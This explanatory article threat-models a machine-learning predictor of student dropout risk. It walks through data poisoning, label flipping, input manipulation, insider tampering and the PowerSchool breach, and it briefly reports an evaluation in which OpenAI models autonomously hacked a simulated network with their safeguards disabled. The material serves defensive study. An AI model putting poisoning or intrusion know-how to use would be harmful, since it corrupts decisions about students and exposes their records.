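# Threat modelling a machine-learning predictor of student outcomes

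## What a student-risk predictor does and what a threat model asks of it

A student-risk predictor is a model that turns a student's records into an estimated chance of a bad outcome, such as failing a course, dropping out or not graduating on time. Schools usually build an early warning system around it, with a dashboard where staff see the results, a cutoff beyond which a student counts as at risk, and procedures for what staff should do next. The system is meant to find students who need help while help can still change the outcome. Some early warning systems use a fixed rule instead of machine learning, such as flagging anyone who has missed a tenth of the school year.

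In June 2025, 62% of American public schools used a universal screening tool that draws on student-level data to identify students at risk. This figure is from a survey by the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), reported in Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025). It covers both trained models and fixed rules, so the share of schools with a machine-learning predictor is probably a good deal lower. NCES also describes the panel's surveys, which principals answer online, as experimental. According to North Dakota's *PIER Tool Report* (2025), between 93% and 97% of the state's special education units monitor attendance, academics and behavior to find students at risk, and 61% report schools where the early warning system works effectively. The obstacles the units name most often are inconsistent use by staff (48%) and a lack of training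 or expertise (45%).

### Following one record

A hypothetical school district uses a risk predictor to score 10,000 students. One ninth-grader ends the 2025–26 school year with 12 days absent, one failed course and no suspensions. The district keeps these facts in its student information system, a database of enrollment, attendance, grades and discipline records. Teachers enter the grades, the front office codes the absences and an assistant principal records any suspension.

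Over the summer, the district exports the records and reduces each student's record to three features, the facts that the model uses as input: days absent, courses failed, and whether the school suspended the student. Someone has to decide whether two half-days count as one absence and whether a failed course still counts after the student passes it in summer school, and these choices affect the scores.

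A model also needs labels, which are the outcomes it learns to predict. Here the label is whether a student failed to graduate on time, and for this ninth-grader it will not exist until the summer of 2029. To produce scores in the fall of 2026, the district therefore has to train on older students. The most recent ninth-graders with a known outcome are those of 2022–23, who were due to graduate in the summer of 2026. The district pairs their ninth-grade features with their labels and fits the model to the pairs. The wait for labels is longer if scoring starts in an earlier grade. It is about seven years in a system like Wisconsin's, which scored students from grade 6, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

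This delay matters for security as much as for statistics. The district cannot compare fall 2026 scores with the students' outcomes until almost three years later, so a fault in the model, accidental or deliberate, can affect decisions about several classes before staff can detect it from outcomes. Staff can look for earlier signs, such as credits earned in tenth grade, but those are substitutes for the label. By then, the evidence of what caused the fault is also old. A record altered in 2022 may first influence a model in 2026, when the person who altered it may have left the district.

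### The model, the score and the cutoff

The invented district uses logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictor. Its formula is:

log-odds = −4 + 0.10 × (days absent) + 1.2 × (failed courses) + 0.8 × (1 if suspended, 0 if not)

If *p* is the chance of not graduating on time, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). For the ninth-grader with 12 absences and one failed course, the log-odds are −4 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0 = −1.6. Since e^1.6 is about 4.95, the score is 1/(1 + 4.95), or about 0.17.

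With these coefficients, one more absence multiplies the odds by about 1.1, a suspension by 2.2 and a failed course by 3.3, so one failed course raises them as much as 12 absences. A student with no absences, failures or suspension scores just under 0.02. Real predictors usually have more features, and many use decision trees or neural networks that nobody could work through on paper like this.

The district flags a student at a probability of 0.25 (log-odds of about −1.10). The ninth-grader, with 12 absences, scores below this cutoff and is not flagged. Seventeen absences would have raised the score to 0.2497, still just below the cutoff, and eighteen would have raised it to 0.27 and produced a flag. A suspension with no further absences would have raised it to 0.31. Because the cutoff turns a gradual scale into a yes or a no, one day's attendance record can decide whether a student near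 the cutoff is flagged.

The result then goes to a dashboard. A counselor may see the score, a color or only the flag, and this choice also determines how much a curious user can learn about the model. The downstream decision is anything that people or software then do because of the score, such as calling home, arranging tutoring, placing a student in a course or allocating money. In Nevada, a vendor's GRAD score has helped decide which students bring their schools extra state funding. The flag has no effect without this step. Education Week (2024) reported on a Harvard study of one large, unnamed district, where the early warning system improved attendance, though not for low-income students and not before students had become chronically absent.

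Staff action also affects the data later used to evaluate or retrain the model. If a flagged student graduates on time because of tutoring, the outcome label will make the flag look like a false alarm.

### How often the flags are right

Of the 10,000 students in the invented district, 1,000 will not graduate on time. The model flags 1,500 students, and 600 of those flags are correct.

| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
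|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged students who go on to have the predicted outcome (600 of 1,500, or 40%). Recall is the share of students with the outcome whom the model flagged (600 of 1,000, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of students without the outcome whom the model flagged (900 of 9,000, or 10%).

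People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. A false positive rate of 10% means that the model flags one in ten of the students who will graduate. Because those students outnumber the others nine to one in this district, six in ten flags are wrong. Accuracy is even more misleading. The model is right about 8,700 students, or 87%, but a model that flagged nobody, and so helped nobody, would be right about 90%.

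All these rates depend on the cutoff. Lowering it catches more of the 400 missed students but adds false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen student with the outcome above a randomly chosen student without it, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC does not measure how many of a counselor's flags will be wrong.

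### How college systems differ

College predictors often use a different kind of record: logs from the online platforms where students do much of their coursework, which record every page view, quiz attempt and submission. The outcome they predict may be the grade in a single course, in which case the label is available within months.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, trained models on data from an undergraduate course in algorithms and programming taught in the first semester of 2022. They applied the models to the same course a year later, where the models reached AUCs above 0.8, and emailed the students predicted to score below 50%. Within two weeks of the intervention, more than 30% of the students identified as at risk visited learning activities they had not used before. Some colleges predict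 over shorter spans. Anido-Rifón and two co-authors (2026), in *Beyond Grades*, used 4,230 student-course records from two platforms at a Mexican public university to predict measures such as missing assignments and exam performance during the semester. Their model accounted for 98% of the variation in those measures, a fit close enough that it is worth checking how much the features and targets overlap, since both come from the platforms' own data.

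Even a short gap between training and use can worsen a model's predictions. Dai and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs, such as a new class that logs in less often, from a change in what the inputs imply, as when a redesigned course makes logging in less important for passing. They cite an earlier analysis of 24 university courses in which most models lost much of their AUC when researchers applied them to a different course, and some did worse than guessing. The gap was one year for the college models, but the invented district's ninth-grade model starts with features that are already more than three years old.

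The two settings also differ in who creates the evidence. A college student can open pages just to look busy, but a ninth-grader cannot directly edit an attendance record because a member of staff enters it. A college that retrains its model every semester will also discover a bad model and train on bad data sooner.

### What goes into a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, how, and with what consequences. The basic vocabulary is small, and security engineers have general checklists, such as STRIDE for security and LINDDUN for privacy.

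An *asset* is anything worth protecting. In the invented district, the assets include the student records, the model, its scores, and the limited tutoring time that the district allocates using those scores. An *adversary* is a person or organization that might deliberately act against an asset, such as a hacker, a principal who wants better numbers, or a vendor that keeps data it should have deleted. Some threats have no adversary. For example, a broken export that doubles every absence would harm students just as much as deliberate tampering.

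A *capability* is something the adversary can do, such as editing attendance records, replacing the model file or requesting scores. It is separate from what the adversary knows, and an analysis that confuses the two will misjudge who poses a threat. An attacker with *white-box* access has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. An attacker with *black-box* access knows little or nothing about the inside and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Many real cases fall in between and are called *gray-box*. For example, if the invented district published its formula, a reader would be a gray-box attacker who knew every coefficient but none of the training records. That reader still couldn't change any absences, while a clerk who can change them may never have seen the formula.

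Security work traditionally sorts damage under three properties. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can learn the records, the scores or the workings of the model. It fails if a counselor shows one family another child's score. *Integrity* means that nobody has improperly altered the records, scores or model, and that the model does what its owners intended. Deleting six absences to keep a student off the list damages it. *Availability* means that staff can get usable scores when they need them. It fails if the dashboard goes down in the week when the school assigns tutors.

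### The NIST taxonomy, placed on the pipeline

The standard catalogue of attacks on machine-learning models is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest final edition is AI 100-2e2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released the draft of a new report under the same title, with comments open until December 18. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out actions by itself. A predictor that sends a number to a dashboard is not agentic, and the 2025 edition's chapter on predictive AI fits it well.

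Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by its stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goals follow the three security properties, with confidentiality renamed "privacy". They list six capabilities. Four are control over training data, the model, the inputs to a finished model, and source code. The fifth, query access, is the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels.

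The table places the main attacks on the district's pipeline. What NIST calls evasion appears under the plainer name of input manipulation.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where it enters | What it would look like in the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, to disrupt | Control of some training data | Past students' features and labels | Someone scrambles old records until the scores are useless for everybody |
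| Clean-label poisoning | Control of training features, but not labels | Past students' features | A clerk edits old absences but cannot change who graduated |
| Targeted poisoning | Control of some training data | Past students' records | False records shift the score of one chosen student or a few |
| Backdoor poisoning | Control of training data and of a current record | Both ends of the pipeline | False records link a rare pattern to low risk, and the attacker later puts that pattern into a live record |
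| Model poisoning | Control of the model | The fitted model | A supplier changes the coefficient 1.2 to 0.2 |
| Input manipulation | Control of a current record | Current students' features | A clerk deletes absences just before scoring |
| Energy-latency attack | Query access | The scoring step | Costly queries slow the service down |
| Model extraction | Query access | Scores or flags | A user works out the four numbers in the formula |
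| Membership inference | Query access | Scores or flags | A user works out whether a former student's record was in the training data |
| Data reconstruction | Query access | Scores or flags | A user recovers facts from a former student's record |
| Property inference | Query access | Scores or flags | A user learns something about the training group as a whole, such as its suspension rate |

Some of these attacks are poorly suited to a small school model. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that require unusually heavy computation, but the district's formula needs the same few multiplications for every student. A backdoor would also be hard to plant. With one coefficient per feature, the formula cannot treat exactly 37 absences as a secret signal while treating 36 and 38 normally, although a large tree-based model might. The attacker would also have to corrupt records, wait for those students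 to be labelled and the model to be retrained, and then alter a current record to trigger the backdoor.

Clean-label poisoning is of practical interest here because labels arrive late. Someone who can edit this year's attendance records generally can't control who graduates in three years, a position that the "label limit" describes fairly well.

One edit can also belong to two rows of the table. Suppose a clerk deletes six of a ninth-grader's absences in June 2026. The deletion lowers the student's score that fall, which is input manipulation. If nobody restores the absences, the false record enters the training data in 2029, once the label exists. It affects the coefficients the same way whatever the clerk intended, but it counts as data poisoning only if the clerk deliberately altered training data to affect the resulting model, and the clerk may have been thinking only of one student.

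The headings used by Vassilev and colleagues can be confusing. They classify indiscriminate data poisoning as an attack on availability because users can no longer rely on the service, even though the scores still arrive on time. Their privacy heading covers both leaks about the people in the training data and theft of the model, which harm different parties. Membership inference harms a former student, while model extraction first harms the model's owner, perhaps a vendor. A district that publishes its formula has already disclosed what model extraction would reveal.

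Most of the evidence behind the taxonomy comes from outside schools. Research on attacks began with spam filters and malware detectors, and much of the later work concerns images. Student records are tabular data (rows and columns), and the attacks on tabular data that Vassilev and colleagues cite are in healthcare, business and finance. Those studies make the attacks credible for a school model with similar inputs, but they don't show that anyone has carried one out against a school.

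The taxonomy also omits problems that matter a great deal to a district. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional computer break-ins to other catalogues, so the table doesn't include a thief who uses a stolen password to copy the whole student information system, even though that thief would get far more data than membership inference could reveal. They also exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy, which leaves out the 900 students whom the invented district flags wrongly and the 400 whom it misses. A threat model for a student-risk predictor has to include these errors.

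## Who could interfere with the system, and what they can reach

Suppose a ninth-grader in the invented district has 18 absences and one failed course, which gives a score of 0.27 and a flag. If somebody deletes six of the absences, the score falls to 0.17 and the flag disappears. The effect is the same whether a classmate used a stolen password, an attendance clerk did the family a favor, or the clerk meant to correct another student's record and opened the wrong one.

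These cases call for different defenses. The classmate has no permission to edit attendance, so a stronger login might be enough to keep the classmate out. The clerk doing a favor has that permission and is misusing it, so a stronger login would not help. The district would need a log of every edit and someone other than the clerk to review it. The clerk who opened the wrong record made a mistake, and a screen asking the clerk to confirm the student's name might have prevented it.

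Telling the cases apart afterward is harder. An edit log normally shows which account changed a record and when, but if the classmate logged in as the clerk, all three deletions would appear under the clerk's name.

### What each actor wants and can reach

The table describes the people and organizations with a plausible reason to interfere with the invented district's system. The third column lists what they can reach in their normal role, without breaking in.

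| Actor | Possible motive | Normal reach | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Losing a flag, changing a grade, a dare | Their own portal account | Usually little, such as guessing a staff password |
| Parents | Removing a flag, or getting tutoring for a child | Absence notes and requests to correct a record | None |
| Teachers and clerks | Doing a favor, avoiding a complaint, saving time | Grades or attendance for the students they handle | None beyond the job |
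| School leaders | Better results on paper, or more funding | Discipline records, coding rules, pressure on staff | None beyond the job |
| Vendors and their contractors | Commercial use of the data, cheaper support | Often the whole database, the model and the scores | Technical skill they already have |
| Outside criminals | Ransom or resale | Nothing, until they get a login or find a flaw | From using a stolen password to original hacking |
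| Other agencies | Using the scores for investigations or eligibility checks | Whatever the district agrees, or has a legal duty, to share | None |

Few of these actors need to know anything about machine learning. A teacher who changes a failing grade to a pass lowers the student's risk score, and may not know that the district has a predictor.

A principal can affect many records without entering any data. If the principal tells the office to count a half-day as a full day present, the absence feature changes for the whole school, and the instruction may look like ordinary policy. A principal judged on graduation rates also has a reason to influence the labels. Recording a student who has stopped attending as a transfer to another school may remove that student from the graduation count, and a model later trained on that record will learn from a false label. Where a high risk score brings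 a school money, as in Nevada, a principal may instead have a reason to make students appear at higher risk.

Parents have legitimate ways to change a record, and most correction requests are genuine. The most dangerous parent may be one whom a court has barred from contact with a child, and who may want the child's home address rather than the score. The district keeps that address in the same database as the attendance data.

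A vendor that hosts the database can reach more than anyone working in a single school, and it may want to use the data for purposes the schools did not intend. PowerSchool, a large American supplier of school software, settled a lawsuit over student privacy while denying wrongdoing. The company told K-12 Dive that it does not sell student data and that schools and districts own it. Even if a vendor has no such motive, its staff and its contractors' staff can also open the records.

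An outside agency may get the scores with the district's full cooperation. The harm then comes from using a score for something it was never built to measure, as when police use a list of struggling students to look for likely offenders. In the invented district, most students on such a list would graduate on time.

### Insider breaches in schools

British figures give some idea of which insiders cause breaches in practice. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), analyzed 215 reports of personal data breaches that insiders in education caused between January 2022 and August 2024. "Insider" means anyone within the organization, such as a pupil or staff member, according to Schools Week's *Pupils behind more than half of ‘insider’ school cyber attacks* (2025).

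Students caused 57% of the incidents, or about 123, according to the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025). Stolen login details accounted for 30% of all incidents, and students were behind 97% of those. That is roughly 63 incidents, about half of the student total. Many of these students had guessed a weak password or found one on a piece of paper. Only 5% of all incidents, about 11, involved sophisticated techniques to get around security controls.

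Many of the 215 cases that the ICO calls insider attacks look more like misuse or mistakes. Poor data protection practices caused 23%, including staff looking at data without a legitimate need, devices left unattended, and staff letting students use their devices. Staff sending data to personal devices caused another 20%, and incorrect settings or access rights caused 17%. Someone can set the wrong access rights on a folder without ill intent, and a better login would not fix the error.

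The percentages cover only breaches that somebody noticed and reported, and they do not measure the chance that a particular school will suffer one. They probably undercount quiet edits by authorized staff, because a clerk who removes a few absences leaves a record that looks normal, while an intrusion with a stolen password can be obvious.

One of the ICO's cases involved altered records. A student used a staff login to enter a college's information system and "viewed, amended or deleted" personal information about more than 9,000 staff, students and applicants. The system held school records, health data and notes on students' welfare. The ICO did not specify how many records the student changed, or whether they included grades or attendance. A college whose predictor used such a database would have to find and restore the altered records before it could trust the current scores or train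 the next model.

In another case, three Year 11 students, aged 15 or 16, used tools from the internet to break passwords and enter a school system with data on more than 1,400 students. They said they wanted to test their skills. The ICO also lists dares, notoriety, money, revenge and rivalries among young hackers' motives. None of these motives concerns a risk score, but a student who deletes records on a dare can still damage the data used to produce one.

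### The PowerSchool breach of December 2024

PowerSchool's products include a student information system that schools use across North America. Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC) investigated how an outsider got into it. Alberta OIPC's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) draws on a forensic report by the security company CrowdStrike. With details from two other sources, the sequence was as follows:

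1. The attacker obtained the username and password of a contractor who did technical support for PowerSchool. When the commissioner asked about the security of its passwords, the company did not explain how the attacker had got them.
2. On December 19, 2024, the attacker used them to log in to PowerSource, a customer support portal that anyone could reach over the internet. The commissioner inferred that the portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.
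3. Inside PowerSource, the attacker used a remote maintenance function that connects support engineers to a customer's student information system. The same username and password worked there too.
4. With a support tool for exporting data, identified by TechTarget, the attacker copied the tables of students and teachers.
5. The data then went to a rented server in Ukraine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student to Plead Guilty to Cyber Extortions*. A threat to leak it worldwide followed, with a demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin.

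PowerSchool discovered the attack on December 28 and told its customers on January 7, 2025. It paid a ransom, but the attacker also demanded money from individual school boards, including those in Toronto and Peel Region, as CHCH reported.

Someone may have misused the former subcontractor's login several times before December, between August 16 and September 17, 2024, according to CP24 (2025). CrowdStrike could not tie that activity to the December attacker, and the available logs did not go back far enough to show whether anyone had reached student data. Plaintiffs suing over the breach allege that data left the system on September 4, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026).

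Estimates of the number of people affected vary. The figures in the extortion threats were more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, and news reports that Alberta OIPC cites give similar totals. The plaintiffs put the figure at about 50 million. Ontario's privacy commissioner counted about 5.2 million Canadians, and Alberta OIPC counted over 700,000 in its province.

The stolen fields also differed from place to place. PowerSchool expected that fewer than a quarter of the affected students had their Social Security numbers stolen, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *PowerSchool Data Breach*. One Alberta school authority reported 593,517 student records, of which 105,884 had an entry in the medical alert field and 15,564 had one in a field for notes about guardians, such as whether there was a custody agreement.

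Five of the 33 school authorities in the Alberta investigation ran the software themselves, four on their own premises and one in its own cloud, and the attacker still got into all five through the remote maintenance function. PowerSchool told the commissioner that this function switched off by default 30 days after installation and that only the customer could turn it back on. Two authorities said they had not known about the function until after the breach. The commissioner concluded that it had almost certainly been on by default and that, even if it had not, PowerSchool's controls fell below a reasonable standard. An outside auditor had included PowerSource in a security recertification in March 2024, nine months before the attack, so a vendor's certificate is weak evidence that any one route into the data is secure.

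### The conviction and the lawsuits

Prosecutors charged Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old college student in Massachusetts, and he pleaded guilty. Global News reported that the court documents do not name PowerSchool, but that the company confirmed Lane was behind its breach. On October 14, 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison (FBC News, *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to four years for data theft, extortion*, 2025) and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution and a $25,000 fine (The Record, *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*). The restitution is close to what the attack cost PowerSchool.

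Canada's federal privacy commissioner dropped an investigation of PowerSchool in July 2025 after the vendor committed to stronger safeguards (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025). In November 2025, Alberta's OIPC found that the 33 school authorities had also failed to protect the data, partly because Alberta law made them responsible for PowerSchool's security gaps. Most had no adequate policies for checking a vendor's security, and most said they had relied on the promises in PowerSchool's contracts.

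On March 18, 2026, before the civil cases had reached trial, the court refused to dismiss some of the claims against PowerSchool and its majority owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Bain had PowerSchool move cybersecurity work to contractors abroad. A week later the court ruled that one of those contractors, Movate, must also face negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the stolen login belonged to a Movate employee. The rulings do not establish who was at fault, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim.

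### What the breach means for a predictor

The invented district's student information system holds both the features and the enrollment history that the district uses to work out the labels. A single stolen login with wide enough access could therefore expose both the current inputs and the training data. The thief could then train a similar model on the stolen records.

Accounts differ on whether the PowerSchool attacker got that much. One Alberta school authority listed attendance, academic records and incident reports among the information involved, and another listed the dates on which students enrolled and left. PowerSchool insists that the attacker copied only the student and teacher tables, which commonly held names, birth dates, addresses and short medical alerts. If the company is right, the attacker took sensitive personal details from many schools but few of the features a predictor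 uses.

The prosecutors and Alberta OIPC describe what data the attacker copied, but neither mentions a predictive model or any change to grades or attendance. That is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because checking the records for alterations was not among the aims that Alberta OIPC lists for CrowdStrike's investigation. Those aims were to find out how and when the attacker got in, where they went, what data they saw or took, and whether they were still there.

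A district with a predictor would need to make that check, which requires old logs. The invented district's edit logs would have to go back more than three years, as far as its training records do. The PowerSchool logs did not cover even the few months between August and December.

Keeping old records also gives a thief more to take. The PowerSchool breach reached far beyond current students and teachers, according to Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026). After a 2021–22 breach that involved 10.1 million students, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the school software company Illuminate to limit how long it keeps data, according to GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026). But the district cannot train a predictor on records it has deleted. It could reduce this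 conflict by keeping only the three features and the label for past students, without names or addresses.

### Outside criminals in 2026

Attacks on education services have continued. *College Board cyberattack exposes user data, disrupts financial aid service* (Phillips, 2026) reported in November that attackers had hit the nonprofit behind the SAT. The attack exposed user data and disrupted a service students use to apply for financial aid, so it damaged both confidentiality and availability. A similar outage could cut counselors off from their dashboard even if the attackers had no interest in the scores.

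AI has also made intrusion cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

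## Corrupted training data

If enough of the old records and graduation labels in the invented district's training data are false, its model will misjudge students whose own records are accurate.

### Poisoning and problems that resemble it

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to make the resulting model perform worse or behave as the attacker wishes. Training data can also cause a model to make wrong predictions when there is no attacker.

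Clerical errors, such as typing 21 absences instead of 12, tend to go in both directions, so they usually add more noise than bias to a model's predictions. Historical bias can exist even in accurate records. If one school suspended students for conduct that other schools ignored, the model still treats those suspensions as equal to suspensions anywhere else. Accurate records can also become inconsistent over time. If the district began counting two half-days as one absence in 2024, then 12 absences in an old record and 12 in a new one describe different attendance.

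These problems need different checks. Comparing the database with the original attendance sheets would catch the typing error and most tampering. It would miss the biased suspension and the outdated counting rule, because in both cases the sheet and the database match.

Some people falsify records for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a school might list a dropout as a transfer to improve its graduation rate. This falls outside the definition of poisoning, but it affects the model in the same way, so it can fairly be called "unintended poisoning".

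### Which part of the record, and whose scores

An attacker can change the features, the label or both. Changing only the label, which security researchers call *label flipping*, helps the attacker because the altered row still looks plausible. For example, it is unusual but possible for a student with 30 absences to graduate on time.

Flipped labels can also do far more damage than altered features. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on four datasets about spam, phone malware, molecules and an eye disease. Flipping 35% of the labels in the molecule data cut accuracy from 92% to 69%. Setting features to zero, or replacing them with misleading or impossible values, made little difference, plausibly because a forest with dozens of features can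 still use the undamaged ones. The invented district's formula has only three features, so edited absences might matter more there.

*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semi-targeted" for an attack aimed at one class or subset of cases. Such an attack is broader than one that shifts the scores of a few chosen students, but narrower than one that disrupts the whole model. In the district, someone might use it to hide the risk at a single school.

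### Two hundred false labels

Suppose the district's training class has 10,000 students, of whom 1,000 did not graduate on time. Somebody picks 200 of those 1,000 at random and records them as graduates. This mislabels 20% of the non-graduates but only 2% of all students.

Let *p* be the true chance that a student with certain features does not graduate on time, and let *r* be the share of non-graduates with those features whose labels are false. A model trained on the records can then learn only a reduced rate:

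learned probability = *p* × (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is 0.2 for every kind of student, so every probability shrinks to 0.8 of its true value. The probability for a ninth-grader with 18 absences and one failed course drops from 0.27 to about 0.22, so the student is no longer flagged. The fixed cutoff of 0.25 now acts like a cutoff of about 0.31 (0.25/0.8), and a student with one failed course and no suspension needs 21 absences to be flagged, up from 18.

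If the district instead flags the 15% of students with the highest scores, the attack achieves almost nothing. Multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves the order of the students unchanged, so the same 1,500 get flags. (A refitted logistic regression can only approximate the shrunken probabilities, so a few students near the cutoff might change places.)

Routine testing could easily miss the problem if the test records come from the same corrupted source. Of the 600 non-graduates whom the top-15% rule flags, about 120 would be falsely labelled as graduates. Measured precision would fall from 40% to 32%, but measured recall would stay at 60%, since the rule would flag 480 of the 800 recorded non-graduates. The average score would also match the recorded non-graduation rate of 8%. The district's staff might conclude that more students had graduated that year.

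### The same 200 labels at one school

The top-15% rule gives no such protection when the false labels are concentrated. Suppose one high school has 1,000 of the 10,000 students and 250 of the non-graduates, and someone there records 200 of the 250 as graduates. Then *r* is 0.8 at that school and zero everywhere else.

If the model includes each student's school as a feature, the ninth-grader with 18 absences and one failed course scores about 0.05 at the tampered school, while a student elsewhere with 12 absences and one failed course still scores 0.17. The student at greater risk now ranks lower, and ranking by percentile preserves this error in the list of flags. The district still records an 8% non-graduation rate, as it did when the false labels were scattered.

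Leaving the school out of the model does not remove the damage, because other features can partly substitute for it. For example, the tampered school might rarely suspend anyone and have had half of the district's non-graduates with many absences but no suspension. For students with that pattern, *r* would be about 0.4 in every school, so a true probability of 0.27 would shrink toward 0.16. These students would move down the list across the district, and suspended students would take their places.

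### A poisoning experiment on student data

Few experiments have poisoned real student records. Khalil, Shakya and Liu (2025) did so in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Education* to test whether federated learning resists label flipping better than ordinary training.

In ordinary, or central, training, all the records go into one place. In federated learning, each participant (a "client") keeps its own records and trains a copy of the model on them. It sends only the resulting numbers to a server, which combines them and returns a shared model for the next round. Suppose three schools trained the district's formula this way. Two honest schools might each get a coefficient of 1.2 for a failed course, while a school with false labels gets 0.3. A plain average gives 0.9, which is closer to the honest schools' value but still too low.

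Khalil and colleagues used one dataset of 395 secondary-school mathematics students and another of 4,424 students in higher education. They split the training among three clients and randomly flipped about half the training labels at one of them. The table gives recall for the three kinds of model they tested. A support vector machine separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap.

| Dataset and model | Central, clean | Central, poisoned | Federated, clean | Federated, poisoned |
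|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395 students, random forest | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 395 students, support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 395 students, logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4,424 students, random forest | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 4,424 students, support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 4,424 students, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

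The attack's most striking effect was on the random forest on the small dataset. On the larger dataset, it barely changed the performance of any model. The central logistic regression's recall fell by 0.21 on the small dataset, which is hard to reconcile with Khalil and colleagues' description of the effect on logistic regression and support vector machines as close to negligible.

The largest drop in accuracy, from 96.2% to 87.3% for the centrally trained forest, amounts to only seven fewer correct predictions. The test set was a fifth of the 395 records, or 79 students, and the number predicted correctly fell from 76 to 69.

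The comparison between federated and central training is fair only if both had the same share of false labels, and Khalil and colleagues do not give the share for central training. In the federated arm, flipping half the labels at one of three equal clients would make a sixth of all labels false. If half of all labels were flipped in the central arm, its share was three times as large, and its worse results would prove little. The central share was probably well under half, though it may not have been a sixth. Flipping half the labels at random in a dataset with two outcomes destroys all the information in them, so a model trained on them should do no better than guessing, yet the centrally trained logistic regression on the small dataset still had an AUC of 0.90.

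Khalil and colleagues say that clients send weights or gradients to the server. A random forest has neither, so it is unclear what the server combined in that case, which is also where federated learning looked best.

For now, the experiment is weak evidence that federated learning limits the influence of one bad participant. But the server never receives the records, so it cannot inspect them for false labels, and Khalil and colleagues warn that such attacks often go undetected for this reason. They also suspect that a targeted attack would do more harm than their random one. A single district that already holds all its schools' records would gain little from federated learning, which better suits several districts that want a shared model without pooling their students' data.

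### Students who game tutoring software

Students can also spoil training data simply by the way they use software. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studied models that use a student's answers to estimate which skills the student has mastered, so that tutoring software can choose the next exercise. Many students "game" such software by guessing rapidly or clicking through hints until the answer appears.

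Real examples of gaming are expensive to label, so Liu and colleagues simulated it. They took about 943,000 records from 1,709 middle-school students and 240,000 from 59 high-school algebra students, and added false behavior to the training data at rates of 5%, 25% and 50%. They then tested three kinds of model on clean data:

- *Random errors* turned correct answers into wrong ones. AUC fell by 15.2% on average, and by 28% in the worst case.
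- *Hint abuse* added bursts of hint requests, often followed by a correct answer. AUC fell by 1.8% on average in the one dataset where the software offered hints.
- *Systematic trial and error* added quick wrong attempts that ended in a right one. The average change was close to zero.

These are percentages of the original AUC, so a drop of 15.2% would take an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.68.

The attack is labelled "random", but it only changed right answers to wrong, whereas a student who guesses will sometimes be right. The invented district's false labels also ran in one direction, but the ranking held up there, while here the AUC fell sharply. This may be partly because two of the three models use a student's earlier answers as features for predicting the next one, so one false answer corrupts both features and labels. That can't fully explain the result, because the largest drop occurred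 in a model that uses the number of earlier attempts but not whether they were correct.

The gaming may have harmed students even if the AUC stayed stable. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who abuses hints may appear to have mastered a skill and then get exercises that are too hard.

These findings are only indirect evidence about dropout models. A tutoring model predicts an answer that arrives moments later, and learns from hundreds or thousands of answers per student. The district's model has one label per student, which arrives three years after the features. Students also produce the tutoring data themselves, while staff enter the absences and grades that the district's model uses. The findings apply better to college predictors that use clicks and quiz attempts, though even there nobody knows how much real gaming the training data contains.

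### Ghost students

Some training records at US colleges come from "ghost students", fake enrollments that criminals create with invented or stolen identities to collect financial aid. The criminals aren't targeting the risk predictor, but a ghost student that enrolls, collects the aid and disappears leaves a record that looks like a dropout's.
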